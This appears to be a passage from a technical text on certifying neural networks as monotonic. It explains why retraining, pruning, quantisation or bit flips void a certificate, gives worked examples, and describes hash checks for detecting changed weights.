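A certificate applies to one set of weights. Retraining or fine-tuning produces a new network, which may not be monotonic even if the weights have hardly changed. For example, if fine-tuning changes only the constant 1.8 in the repaired network, to 1.92, the third unit now switches on after the second, and the slope in x is −1 where x + y lies between 1.9 and 1.92. With y = 1, raising x from 0.9 to 0.92 lowers the score from 1.8 to 1.78. Testing at random points would rarely detect this, because the affected strip covers less than 0.2% of the square.

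Recertification can take a long time. Rerunning all the monotonicity queries for each new version of the wildfire detector takes about 126 processor-hours. A tester can first run the new network on earlier counterexamples, which takes almost no time and may immediately show that the network is not monotonic. If the previous proof was a list of cases, the tester can also try the same cases on the new weights before starting a new search. Designs that are monotonic for any weights avoid most of this work.

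Changes other than retraining also require a new check. Pruning removes weights, quantisation rounds them, and a software update may change the order of additions or how missing values are handled. The certificate should therefore identify the exact weights file, the version of the preprocessing code, the number format and the decision rule. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets the system check that it has loaded the certified weights.

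Weights can even change while the system is running, if radiation or an attacker alters the memory that holds them. A floating-point number stores its sign in a single bit. If that bit flips in the last weight of the repaired network, +3 becomes −3, and the slope in x falls to 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 where all three units are on. Wurm proves that it is ∀ℝ-complete to decide whether a ReLU network stays safe under every change of its weights within given ranges, so this is probably harder than verifying the network with fixed weights. The system can detect changes to the weights by regularly recomputing the hash of the weights in memory.
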